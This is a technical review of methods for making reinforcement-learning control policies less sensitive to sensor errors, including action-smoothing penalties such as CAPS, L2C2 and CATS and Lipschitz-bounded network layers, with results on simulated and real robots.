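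Adversarial training also worked better on Walker2d when the attacker was learned. In ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), the policy trains against the current attacker, then the attacker trains against the new policy, and the cycle repeats. With an ordinary network, ATLA kept a reward of 2,213 on Walker2d, while training against a weak, critic-based attack kept 733. But on Ant, ATLA kept only 33 without the penalty. Ant has 111 readings, so a network can be steep in many more directions, and an attacker may never find most of them during training.

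Smoothing cannot remove every weakness. Zhang and colleagues show this in a small grid world where the policy is a lookup table, not a neural network. An attacker that shifts the observed position by one cell can still keep the agent running into a trap. A policy that remembers past observations and actions almost eliminates the damage from the same attacker, because the history contains information about the true position that a single false reading lacks. The combined method in the table also uses a network with memory.

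The penalties also account for only one step at a time. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which introduced the PA-AD attack, shows with an example that an attacker who looks only at the immediate effect is not the strongest. The build-up of alternating errors on the cart is a simple case of this. Andam and colleagues later used a much larger set of attackers to bring some protected policies close to collapse.

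### CAPS, L2C2 and LCP

Some penalties take less computation because they sample a nearby state instead of searching for one. The spatial term of CAPS draws a state from a Gaussian around the current one and penalises the difference between the policy's actions in the two states. CAPS also penalises differences between successive actions, so its published results don't isolate the effect of the spatial term.

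L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint) adapts the neighbourhood to the system's motion. It multiplies the change in each reading over one time step by a random number between −1 and 1, and adds the result to that reading. The neighbourhood is therefore wider along readings that change quickly. If a reading never changes in training, the neighbourhood has no width along it, so the penalty does not limit the slope in that direction.

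Several robotics projects use a simplified L2C2 with one random number for all the readings, which makes a large difference in off-data directions. If two sensors always agree, independent random numbers make their simulated readings disagree, so the penalty grows with k. A single random number moves both readings equally, so the penalty does not depend on k.

LCP (Lipschitz-constrained policies) directly penalises the squared gradient of a sampled action's log-probability with respect to the observation, but does not enforce a constraint. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed variance v for each action, the penalty averages ‖J‖_F²/v, so it is stronger when the policy explores less. If training can adjust v, it can lower the penalty by making the policy noisier without making it less steep.

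### The 2026 redesign of L2C2

L2C2 often smooths very little. In Ahn and colleagues' tests with PPO, it gave worse smoothness scores than training without a penalty on four of five tasks, with differences ranging from slight to clear. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, trace this to three faults in its implementation.

L2C2's distance weighting is supposed to penalise nearby observations more strongly, with weights from 0.01 for the nearest to 0.0001 for the farthest. It measures distance by the largest absolute value among the random numbers. With Hopper's 11 readings, this value averages 0.92 and is below 0.5 in one draw out of 2,048, so nearly every sample gets about the smallest weight. The remedy raises the distance to a power that grows with the number of readings, aiming for an average weight near 0.001. The formula for the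 power neglects a small constant, and with these weight limits the average is closer to 0.0004.

The measure of how much the actions differ was also unsuitable. L2C2 used the Hellinger distance, which never exceeds 1. For two Gaussians with equal spread and means d standard deviations apart, its square is 1 − exp(−d²/8). The slope of this function is largest at d = 2. At d = 10 it is about 30,000 times smaller, so training hardly corrects the sharpest changes in the policy. The redesign uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this case is d²/2 and gets steeper as d grows. It estimates the divergence from a sampled action a with the expression

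ln(p(a)/q(a)) + q(a)/p(a) − 1

where p and q are the two action distributions. The last two terms average zero, and they keep every individual estimate from being negative.

The remaining fault is averaging over the batch. A Lipschitz constant depends on the worst case, but an average gives the same weight to states where the policy is already smooth. The new version replaces the average by

T ln Σ exp(pᵢ/T)

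where pᵢ is the weighted penalty for sample i and T is the batch average of these penalties. A sample with five times the average penalty then has about 55 times as much influence on the update as an average one. The method still draws only one random neighbour per state, so it emphasises the worst draws in the batch without searching for the worst error.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka compared the versions on a double pendulum, Hopper and a 15-segment swimmer, with two learning algorithms and 20 random seeds. The tests included Gaussian observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The new version reduced the change between successive actions in all six combinations of task and algorithm, and the return rose in all of them except Hopper with one algorithm. The original version had almost no effect, and the simplified one smoothed the actions in five of the six combinations.

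LCP made the actions jitter on the double pendulum with one algorithm and was inconsistent elsewhere. Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute this to LCP's extremely small neighbourhood. Their explanation fits the ripple example, where the slope at a point poorly predicted the response to a realistic error. But they adjusted LCP's weight so that training went smoothly on the double pendulum and used the same adjustment for the other tasks, so tuning it separately for each task might have improved LCP's results.

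The three remedies seem to depend on each other. Adding just one of them to the original did not significantly improve the results, while removing one from the new version made the results much worse. The distance weighting mattered least, perhaps partly because the correction is weaker than intended.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka then trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in simulation and ran ten trials on the real robot with a fixed sequence of speed commands. The new penalty made the motion smoother, reduced joint speeds and torques, and lowered the estimated work. The tracking error did not differ significantly from that of the policy with no added penalty. The simplified L2C2 helped slightly after 8,000 training iterations but was worse on nearly every measure after 20,000. These trials did not include LCP.

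With faster sideways commands and no pauses between them, the robot without the penalty fell over, while the one with the new penalty stayed up. This is useful evidence about real motion, but a sudden new command is an actual change in the input, so this is different from a test of sensor error.

### The cost in return

A penalty on every direction also reduces slopes that the task needs. In the two-sensor example, let X be the average of x² and c the curvature of Q in the action. With the penalty λσ²‖J‖_F², the best linear policy responds to x with a slope of

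cX / (cX + λσ²)

instead of 1. If cX = 1 and λσ² = 0.1, the slope is 0.91. The same penalty costs much more of the response where Q is flatter, with the slope falling to 0.5 at cX = 0.1, but the lost slope also matters less there.

On the robots, the penalties sometimes reduced performance substantially. With exact readings, SA-PPO scored about half as much as plain PPO on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the largest weight that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2021 lowered the score with exact readings to 1,436, and no weight made SA-PPO as robust as their combined method. In Kobayashi and Yamanaka's tests on Ant, where the reward depends on speed, stronger smoothing also made the robot do worse. Ahn and colleagues compared the spatial term of CAPS with a penalty on successive actions alone. The two gave similar returns under moderate smoothing, but the spatial term reduced return much more under strong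 smoothing.

Penalties can also raise the return. On the simulated humanoid, SA-PPO scored 6,624 with exact readings, compared with 5,271 for plain PPO, and Zhang and colleagues found a consistent advantage over at least 15 training runs. A penalty can't raise the highest return possible under the original reward, so it must have helped training find a better policy than plain PPO did. Shen and colleagues suggest that smoothness narrows the range of policies that training has to search.

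### What a small penalty rules out

If the squared action change averages 0.0001 over the training states and random errors, at most 1% of the combinations of state and error can change the action by more than 0.1. This follows from Markov's inequality for any network. But the bound applies only to random errors around the training states. An attacker can choose errors from that 1% every time, and a robot on unfamiliar ground may visit states outside the training set.

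A narrow spike can survive for the same reason. On average, the narrowest spike in the earlier table would contain about 0.2 states out of a million stored. Adding random errors to the states moves some draws into the spike and others out of it, so the share of draws inside it stays about the same. With batches of 256, roughly 50 draws would land in the spike during a million updates. A gradient search is no better at finding the spike if the policy is flat around it.

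A worst-case penalty supports a stronger claim only if the maximisation is exact or gives an upper bound, and SGLD does neither. Convex relaxation gives a valid upper bound for each reading it checks, but a low average of these bounds during training doesn't certify the policy's behaviour on readings that the robot receives later.

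## Does smoothing actions over time also reduce sensitivity to sensor noise?

The rate of change of a policy's action, introduced earlier as J(ds/dt + de/dt), has a motion term, J ds/dt, and a noise term, J de/dt. Both contain the same Jacobian but apply it along different directions. The state can only move as the physics allows, while the error can point anywhere. Ahn and colleagues therefore use the bound

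‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖ ‖de/dt‖

When sensor readings are exact, actions change only because the system moves, so a policy can act smoothly in simulation even if it is very sensitive to input changes in directions in which the system doesn't move.

A temporal penalty reduces the motion term. It adds the squared difference between the actions at successive states s and s′ to the actor's loss. To first order,

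‖μ(s′) − μ(s)‖² ≈ ‖J(s′ − s)‖²

so each transition constrains J only along s′ − s. Take the policy μ(s) = 0.1s₁ + 20s₂ and a system that moves by 0.1 along s₁ at each step while s₂ stays at 0. The action changes by 0.01 per step, which gives a penalty of only 0.0001. But an error of 0.05 in the reading of s₂ changes the action by 1, a hundred times as much.

Training usually includes transitions in many directions, and the network uses the same weights for all of them. For a linear policy with one action, the average penalty is J C Jᵀ, where C is the average of (s′ − s)(s′ − s)ᵀ. This limits the slope in every direction in which some transition changes the state, but not in other directions. In the earlier example with two sensors that always agree, successive actions differ by the change in x for every k, so a temporal penalty does not favour k = 1 over k = 50.

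### The temporal term of CAPS

CAPS combines a spatial penalty with a temporal one, λ‖μ(s_t) − μ(s_{t+1})‖. Mysore and colleagues first tested CAPS on a task with a single reading, the distance to a goal. The action moves the system directly, so the best action equals the reading. Plain TD3 learned nearly an on-off rule and kept overshooting, while TD3 with CAPS learned a policy close to this ideal straight line. With only one state variable, noise can only shift the reading along the path the system travels, so smoothing over time also reduces the response to noise.

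The two penalties gave different results on a drone, which has several sensor readings. Mysore and colleagues trained ten PPO controllers with each penalty and flew them on a real drone. The smoothness scores below are multiplied by 1,000.

| Penalty | Score in simulation | Score in flight | Tracking error in flight (degrees/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal only | 0.056 | 1.10 | 7.8 |
| Spatial only | 0.021 | 0.37 | 14.9 |
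| Both | 0.021 | 0.16 | 9.3 |

Mysore and colleagues conclude that temporal smoothing alone is more sensitive to the change from simulation to reality. Their results only partly support this. From simulation to the real drone, the score rose about 20-fold with the temporal penalty alone, 18-fold with the spatial penalty alone, and eightfold with both. Most of the gap between the two single penalties therefore already existed in simulation. The real drone's dynamics also differed from the simulator's, so sensor noise may account for only part of these increases.

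Temporal penalties can also slow a controller too much. *L2C2* (2022) points out that the penalty links each action to the next along the whole trajectory, which pushes the policy towards a constant action. If the action can change by only 0.01 per step, going from 0 to 1 takes 100 steps.

### Grad-CAPS and ASAP

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, propose Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in the rate at which the action changes:

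‖(a_{t+1} − a_t) − (a_t − a_{t−1})‖

The action sequences 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 0 have the same CAPS penalty because each step has size 1. Their Grad-CAPS penalties are 0 and 2, so Grad-CAPS does not penalize a policy for changing its action quickly at a constant rate. If the policy's Jacobian J hardly varies over the two steps, the Grad-CAPS penalty constrains J only along s_{t+1} − 2s_t + s_{t−1}, the direction in which the system accelerates.

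Training could also lower this penalty by shrinking every change in the action. To prevent this, Grad-CAPS divides the penalty by the total displacement a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}, so that changes of +15 and −10 get the same penalty as +3 and −2. But the final formula multiplies by tanh(1/displacement) instead, to avoid huge values when the displacement is small. This makes the correction weak at the usual action scale. For a single action between −1 and 1, the factor lies between 0.46 and 1, so shrinking every change tenfold still lowers the penalty at least 4.6-fold.

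With SAC on HalfCheetah, Grad-CAPS matched plain SAC's return (13,092 versus 13,060) but reduced the average change between successive actions by only 10%. CAPS reduced it by 39%, but its return fell to 10,126. On the simulated humanoid, Grad-CAPS reduced the change by a third without lowering the return. Neither method helped with TD3 on a cart-pole task, where successive actions differed more than they did under plain TD3.

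ASAP, by Kwak and Hwang, combines a version of the Grad-CAPS term with a spatial term. The spatial term treats two states as similar if the system could have reached either from the same previous state. A second output of the actor network predicts the next action from the previous state, and the penalty pulls the actual action towards this prediction. Kwak and Hwang prove that similar states lie within 2Kσ of each other, where σ is the largest random disturbance and K is how strongly a disturbance moves the next state. Without disturbances this distance is zero, so in a deterministic simulator similar states differ only because of the random actions the policy takes to explore.

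Most of ASAP's smoothing seems to come from its temporal term. With PPO on Hopper, the smoothness score was 1.71 without a penalty, 0.24 with the temporal term alone and 0.18 with both the temporal and spatial terms. The spatial term helped more on Walker2d, where the corresponding scores were 1.76, 0.54 and 0.35.

### Penalties in the reward

Many robotics projects subtract a penalty such as w‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² from the reward instead of adding one to the actor's loss. The penalty then affects the actor only through estimates of the return. This also changes the task, and a large penalty can make standing still more rewarding than trying something difficult.

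Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, subtracted 0.05 from the reward whenever a simulated car chose a different action from the one before. This penalty reduced oscillation on a two-way road with all three algorithms tested, but backfired at an intersection, where rewards were rare. They suspect that it disrupted the reward structure and led the policies to poor local optima. The car chose from a short list of actions, so the result may not apply directly to continuous control.

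In the continuous control experiments in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), a large reward penalty on action changes slowed learning. The simulated characters eventually imitated most motions better, but failed to learn a backflip, which probably requires the action to change rapidly.

A smoothness reward may also fail to transfer to hardware. Mysore and colleagues compared CAPS with the best controller from Neuroflight, an earlier drone project that relied on carefully designed rewards for smooth control. In flight, the Neuroflight controller had a smoothness score of 4.3, compared with 0.16 for CAPS (lower is smoother), and drew 22.9 amperes, compared with 4.9 for CAPS. However, it tracked the pilot's commands better, with an error of 5.2 degrees per second, compared with 9.3 for CAPS.

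*Athena-WBC* (2026) finds that reward penalties limit how well a humanoid tracks its target motion, but that training for tracking alone does not produce a usable controller. Without any smoothness term, high-frequency activity was higher than with a reference controller on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips. CAPS gave the best tracking, but its high-frequency activity was below the reference on only 584 clips, while Grad-CAPS was below it on most clips.

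### How a temporal penalty can reach other directions

Ahn and colleagues argue that a temporal penalty also reduces sensitivity to noise, even without a spatial term. Their method, CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness), uses the squared version of the CAPS temporal term:

L_T = E‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²

Suppose two states u and v can both lead to the same next state s′. The penalty pulls μ(u) and μ(v) towards μ(s′), and so towards each other. To measure this effect, draw u and v independently from the states that led to s′, and let L_S be the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² over all such draws and all s′.

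For a fixed s′, let m be the average action over the states that led to it. The penalty then splits into two parts:

E‖μ(u) − μ(s′)‖² = E‖μ(u) − m‖² + ‖m − μ(s′)‖²

The spread around the average, E‖μ(u) − m‖², is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Averaging over s′ therefore gives

L_T = ½L_S + E‖m − μ(s′)‖²

The last term cannot be negative, so L_S ≤ 2L_T. For example, suppose two equally likely states with actions 0.4 and 0.6 lead to a state with action 0.5. Then L_T is 0.01. Two independent draws pick different states half the time, so L_S is 0.04/2 = 0.02, which equals 2L_T.

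The proof covers only states that share a next state. To extend it to sensor noise, Ahn and colleagues assume that nearby states often have overlapping sets of possible next states. If every next state had only one possible predecessor, L_S would be zero for every policy, even one whose actions change sharply between nearby states.

The mass on a frictionless track shows how the overlap can be limited to certain directions. With a mass of 1 kg and time steps of 0.05 s, a simple simulation is

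x′ = x + 0.05v, v′ = v + 0.05u

Random exploration varies the force u, so two states with different velocities can reach the same next state if their forces also differ and their positions differ by −0.05 times the velocity difference. States that differ only in position never share a next state, so the bound on L_S constrains the policy's slope almost entirely along the velocity. The penalty also limits the slope along the direction of motion, which includes changes in position, but this effect doesn't depend on shared next states.

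CATS increases the penalty weight linearly from zero to its full value over training, so that the policy can learn the task before it has to act smoothly. With SAC on Ant, the return was 4,251 with this schedule, 3,129 with a constant weight of half the final value, and 2,572 with the full weight throughout. Plain SAC scored 3,656. The schedule gave a higher return than both constant weights in five of six comparisons.

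### What CATS achieved

Ahn and colleagues tested PPO and SAC on Ant, Hopper, LunarLander, Pendulum and Walker2d, with ten training runs for each combination and ten test episodes per run. CATS reduced the smoothness score by 63.2% on average, with reductions ranging from 7% for PPO on LunarLander to 91% for PPO on Ant. The average return was at least as high as the baseline's in all ten combinations.

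The comparison with other penalties is less fair because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS for these experiments but took the settings for CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP from the earlier ASAP work. Some of those methods might have done better with new settings.

The next table shows the results at 0.5, the highest level in the random-noise tests described earlier. CAPS here includes its spatial term.

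| Test | Return: plain | CAPS | CATS | Score: plain | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 1,343 | 1,500 | 1,743 | 1.94 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| SAC, Hopper | 1,114 | 1,063 | 1,846 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.43 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 1,652 | 2,398 | 2,427 | 2.31 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| SAC, Walker2d | 2,902 | 3,082 | 3,583 | 2.59 | 2.26 | 1.71 |

With SAC on Hopper, CATS kept 61% of its noise-free return, compared with 42% for plain SAC. With PPO on Walker2d, CATS was smoother than CAPS without noise, but CAPS was smoother at noise levels of 0.3 and above. The differences are within the uncertainty, though they are consistent with the spatial term helping against strong noise.

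Smoothness scores under noise reflect both the policy's response to errors and the robot's motion. Ahn and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity directly, as the squared change in the action under ten random errors per observation. CATS was about as insensitive to these errors as several methods with explicit spatial penalties, except with SAC on LunarLander. This result is the best evidence for their claim, because independent errors in each reading also change the observation in directions in which the system never moves.

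### Does the proof explain the result?

To check the proof's mechanism, Ahn and colleagues collected 10,000 episodes per policy and grouped transitions that came from different episodes but ended in nearly the same state. With groups of four, CATS reduced the estimate of L_S from 0.384 to 0.006 for PPO on Hopper and from 0.535 to 0.038 on Walker2d. Any generally flatter policy would also lower the estimate, because states with similar next states are often close together. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the effect of shared next states from that of a smaller Jacobian overall.

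Averaging over many directions of motion, as described at the start of this section, could also explain much of the result. A walking robot moves its joints in many combinations, and a network whose output changes little in response to all of them may also change little in response to most random sensor errors. This explanation doesn't require next states to overlap. Like the proof, it fails for two sensors that always agree.

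Ahn and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise to the next state used in the penalty. On LunarLander and Pendulum this lowered the policy's sensitivity further but also reduced its performance. To first order, noise with standard deviation σ in each reading changes the average penalty to

‖J(s′ − s)‖² + σ²‖J‖_F²

The added term is the same one that the random spatial penalties in the previous section produce. The extension therefore protects against errors in every direction because it reintroduces a spatial penalty, which also brings back some of that penalty's drawbacks. Training on noisy readings has a similar effect. The errors differ between successive readings, so the temporal penalty also penalizes the change in action they cause.

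All these noise tests used random errors. With Hopper's 11 readings, the √d rule from earlier means the worst error can change a single action about 3.3 times as much as a random error of the same length. A policy that is steep in just one direction could do well in these tests and still fail under a deliberate attack or a constant bias in that direction.

### Trials on a robot arm

Ahn and colleagues also trained PPO policies in simulation for a Franka robot arm, then ran the most successful policy for each method on the real arm. In one task the arm had to hold its hand near a target for a second, and in the other it had to put down a cube.

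| Task | PPO | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 5 cm of the target | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Stay within 10 cm of the target | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Place the cube | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

CATS and CAPS both removed most of the oscillation, which clearly helped the arm stay within 10 cm of its target. But in simulation CATS had succeeded every time with a stricter 5 cm limit, so smooth actions solved only part of the transfer problem. Each method had only one policy in the trials, and the cube results are too close to tell the methods apart. The trials also don't isolate the effect of sensor noise, because the real arm differed from the simulated one in other ways.

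### Other comparisons

Rankings of smoothing methods vary between studies. In the PAVE experiments by Lee and colleagues, adding ASAP to TD3 on LunarLander lowered the return from 228 to 168 and raised the smoothness score, where lower is better, from 1.81 to 2.06. With SAC, ASAP cut the score on the same task by more than half. *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) built on the same code and also used five training runs per method, but there ASAP beat plain TD3 on LunarLander in both return and smoothness. With SAC on Hopper, ASAP's score was 10% below the baseline's in *DAMPER*, compared with 48% below in the PAVE experiments. Five runs are probably too few to rank these methods reliably.

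Results from Ko and colleagues also support simple temporal penalties. They trained TD3 with only a penalty on the squared difference between successive actions, using 20 weights for the penalty. On LunarLander, Ant and Hopper, some of these weights gave both a higher return and smoother actions than several more complicated methods. However, picking the best of 20 weights favours the simple penalty in this comparison.

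Their own method, DAMPER, removes any part of the penalty's gradient that opposes the actor's usual gradient, then scales the rest relative to the actor's gradient. With TD3 on Hopper, this reduced the smoothness score from 3.06 to 0.24 and the return from 3,604 to 3,078. When they kept the opposing part, the score fell to 0.05, but the return fell to 317.

The PAVE experiments also tested several penalties under sensor noise. These are the smoothness scores with TD3:

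| Policy | LunarLander, noise 0.01 | LunarLander, noise 0.1 | Walker2d, noise 0.01 | Walker2d, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 1.93 | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.39 |
| CAPS | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAPS | 0.76 | 1.66 | 1.39 | 1.83 |
| ASAP | 2.07 | 2.59 | 1.63 | 2.06 |

On LunarLander, Grad-CAPS was smoother than CAPS at the low noise level but rougher at the high one. Its score rose by 0.91 between the two levels, compared with 0.48 for CAPS and 0.57 for plain TD3. Grad-CAPS penalises only changes in action over time, while CAPS also penalises differences in action between nearby states, which may explain why the added noise affected CAPS less. On Walker2d, Grad-CAPS was the smoothest of the four at both levels.

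## Can the network itself guarantee a limit on sensitivity?

A penalty lowers the policy's slopes at the observations sampled during training. Another approach builds a limit into the network's layers, so the limit holds for every pair of inputs, regardless of the training data.

### Multiplying the layers

A standard network alternates linear layers, Wx + b, with an activation function that acts on each component. Send two inputs, x and y, through one linear layer. The bias b cancels, so

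‖(Wx + b) − (Wy + b)‖₂ = ‖W(x − y)‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖₂ ‖x − y‖₂

where ‖W‖₂, the spectral norm, is the largest singular value of W. ReLU and tanh are 1-Lipschitz, which means that they never move two numbers further apart. Each layer therefore multiplies the distance between the inputs by at most its spectral norm, and a policy μ with n layers satisfies

Lip(μ) ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖Wₙ‖₂

where Lip(μ) is its global Lipschitz constant. Clipping the action to the motor's limits is also 1-Lipschitz, so it preserves the bound. SiLU reaches a slope of about 1.1, which adds a factor of 1.1 for each SiLU layer.

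This bound can be far too high. Take a two-layer network whose first layer multiplies s₁ by 10 and s₂ by 0.1, and whose second layer has weights 0.1 and 10:

μ(s) = 0.1 × max(0, 10s₁) + 10 × max(0, 0.1s₂)

Both spectral norms are about 10, so their product is about 100. But the function is max(0, s₁) + max(0, s₂), whose Lipschitz constant is √2, about 70 times smaller. The second layer shrinks the direction that the first layer stretches most. If all four weights are 1, the network computes the same function and the product is exactly √2.

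Every finite network of this kind has a finite bound because its weights are finite, so it can't represent a true jump. Even the two-sensor policy with k = 50 has a finite constant, about 70. But the bound can be too large to be useful. Three layers with spectral norms of 30 give a bound of 27,000, which allows an error of 0.05 to change the action by 1,350. If the action runs from −1 to 1, it can't change by more than 2 anyway, so a bound further limits the effect of that error only if it is below 40.

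*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) calls the layer product crude. It notes that the most accurate bounds computable in practical time require semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation that is feasible only for fairly small networks.

### Layers with a built-in bound

**Spectral normalisation** divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. This makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, and multiplying its output by γ (the chosen bound, not the discount factor) makes it γ-Lipschitz. Software usually estimates the singular value iteratively, and the estimate can be slightly low, so a strict guarantee requires checking the final weights.

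The division also shrinks the other singular values. A layer with singular values of 10 and 1 ends up with 1 and 0.1, and a signal along the weaker direction in four such layers shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its original size. The network's actual slope may therefore be well below γ.

Some projects normalise only part of the network, which does not guarantee a limit on the sensitivity of the rest. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured the largest input gradient of value networks over 100,000 steps of a game. Normalising only some layers often made the network less smooth than the baseline, even where its score improved. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses spectral normalisation instead of LCP's gradient penalty, mainly because the penalty takes a lot of GPU memory to compute.

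**Orthogonal layers** keep every singular value at exactly 1, so no direction fades. The Cayley transform produces them from an unrestricted square matrix P:

A = P − Pᵀ, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Since Aᵀ = −A, multiplying out WᵀW gives the identity matrix, so W stays orthogonal however training changes P. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), W is a rotation by 90 degrees. AOL (almost orthogonal Lipschitz) layers use a rescaling that takes less computation. It keeps all singular values at or below 1 and tends to push them towards 1.

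A ReLU activation can still lose part of the signal because it discards negative values. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (Zhou, Pereida and colleagues, 2021) combines orthogonal weights with GroupSort, an activation that only sorts its inputs and therefore preserves the length of the gradient. If no layer is wider than the one before it, the slope of a single output equals the chosen limit almost everywhere, so the policy can't be flat over any region.

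**Sandwich layers** limit the matrices before and after the activation jointly:

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b)

Here σ is the activation, Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and the combined matrix [A B] has orthonormal rows. Between any two inputs, an increasing 1-Lipschitz activation multiplies the difference in component i by some dᵢ from 0 to 1. Ψ then cancels, and an input difference Δ becomes an output difference of 2AᵀDBΔ, where D is the diagonal matrix of the dᵢ. For unit vectors p and q, write u = Ap and v = Bq. Since 4uᵢvᵢ ≤ (uᵢ + vᵢ)²,

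2 Σ dᵢuᵢvᵢ ≤ ½ Σ dᵢ(uᵢ + vᵢ)² ≤ ½ ‖Ap + Bq‖² ≤ 1

The last step holds because a matrix with orthonormal rows never lengthens a vector, and the squared lengths of p and q add up to 2. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz, even though its weight matrices can have norms well above 1. Ψ allows the kind of uneven scaling that made the product bound loose in the two-layer example.

**ℓ∞ networks** suit budgets that limit the change in each reading separately. The product bound also holds in the ℓ∞ norm if each layer's spectral norm is replaced by the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (2022) rescales the rows to keep this sum below a trainable limit for each layer.

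SortNet, another ℓ∞ design, computes each neuron's output by adding trainable biases to its inputs, taking absolute values, sorting them and taking a weighted sum. The weights are fixed and add up to at most 1. None of these steps can increase the largest coordinate difference between two input vectors, so the network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm.

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses SortNet for policies that choose from a list of actions. An error of at most ε in each reading changes each action's score by at most ε, so it narrows the gap between two scores by at most 2ε. If the best action leads by a margin m, errors below m/2 in each reading can't change the choice. The outputs of an untrained SortNet drift as layers are added, and correcting this requires a steady set of inputs, which reinforcement learning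 doesn't provide. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary policy first, then train the SortNet to copy it with a larger margin.

| Layer | Constraint | Norm | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation (all layers) | Largest singular value is 1 | ℓ2 | Chosen γ |
| AOL | Singular values are at most 1 | ℓ2 | Chosen γ |
| Cayley | Singular values are exactly 1 | ℓ2 | Chosen γ |
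| Sandwich | Joint condition on two matrices | ℓ2 | Chosen γ |
| Row-sum normalisation | Limit on absolute row sums | ℓ∞ | Product of the limits |
| SortNet | Fixed weights with a sum of at most 1 | ℓ∞ | 1 |

### The pendulum and Pong experiments

In 2024, Barbara and colleagues compared bounded and unconstrained policies, all trained with PPO. On pendulum swing-up, a Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 had a return of −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained network. They computed attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.11 by following the gradient of the return through the simulator. Under attack, the bounded policy kept the pendulum upright with small oscillations, but the unconstrained one could not. If the bounded network outputs the torque directly, these attacks can change it by at most 0.44 N m, out of a full range of 2 N m.

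The same thing happened with exact readings that arrived 0.1 seconds late. A late reading is also an observation error, because the pendulum has moved in the meantime. The settings were tuned for the unconstrained network, which makes the bounded network's result more convincing.

A bound of 3 hurt performance. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the sharp switching of the best swing-up policy. Another possible reason is that balancing needs a minimum gain, which was 5 N m per radian in the earlier pendulum example. This experiment's pendulum had a different torque limit, so that number doesn't apply, but balancing it must also require some minimum gain.

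In the video game Pong, the policy takes images as input and a perfect score is 21. The table shows averages over four training runs. The slopes are the largest a gradient search found, and the last column gives the smallest ℓ2 attack that made the policy lose.

| Policy | Guaranteed bound | Largest slope found | Score | Attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
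| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| AOL | 20 | 7.62 | −9.28 | – |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

Spectral normalisation never produced a winning Pong policy at bounds of 20 or less. Barbara and colleagues suggest that it allows only very smooth networks, none of which play well. The measured slopes only partly support this explanation, because the Sandwich policy with a bound of 5 won easily with a lower slope than the spectrally normalised policy with a bound of 20. Winning therefore doesn't require a steeper policy than spectral normalisation produced. More likely, the method excludes useful functions of the same steepness or makes them hard to find in training. Slow training probably contributed,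 since the spectrally normalised policies learned much more slowly than the unconstrained ones even at higher bounds.

Slope doesn't fully determine robustness. At a bound of 100, the spectrally normalised and Sandwich policies had almost the same measured slope, but beating the Sandwich policy took an attack twice as large. This may be because a policy that plays better has more room for mistakes.

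### LipsNet and LipsNet++

A single global bound applies the same limit everywhere. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, instead let the network adjust its limit. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, give the formula for the local version:

y = K(x) f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

Here f is an ordinary network, ‖∇f(x)‖ is the norm of its Jacobian, K(x) is the output of a small second network, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An extra term in the training loss pushes K(x) down.

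Dividing a function by its slope looks as if it should leave a slope of K. For a ReLU network with a constant K, that is true inside each linear piece, but the output can jump where two pieces meet. Take

f(x) = 1 + x + 9 × max(0, x)

with K = 1. The slope of f is 1 on the left of zero and 10 on the right, while f itself is 1 at zero. The output therefore drops from 1 to 0.1 as x passes zero. *GraN GAN Piecewise Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), which uses a similar division in image generators, accordingly promises only a piecewise Lipschitz constraint.

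A smooth activation turns the jump into a steep slope. Changes in K(x) also add to the slope. If f/‖∇f‖ is about 5 and K rises from 1 to 2 over a distance of 0.1, the output rises by about 5, a slope of about 50. K(x) therefore does not bound the change in output between two inputs, although Song and colleagues describe LipsNet as constraining the Lipschitz constant.

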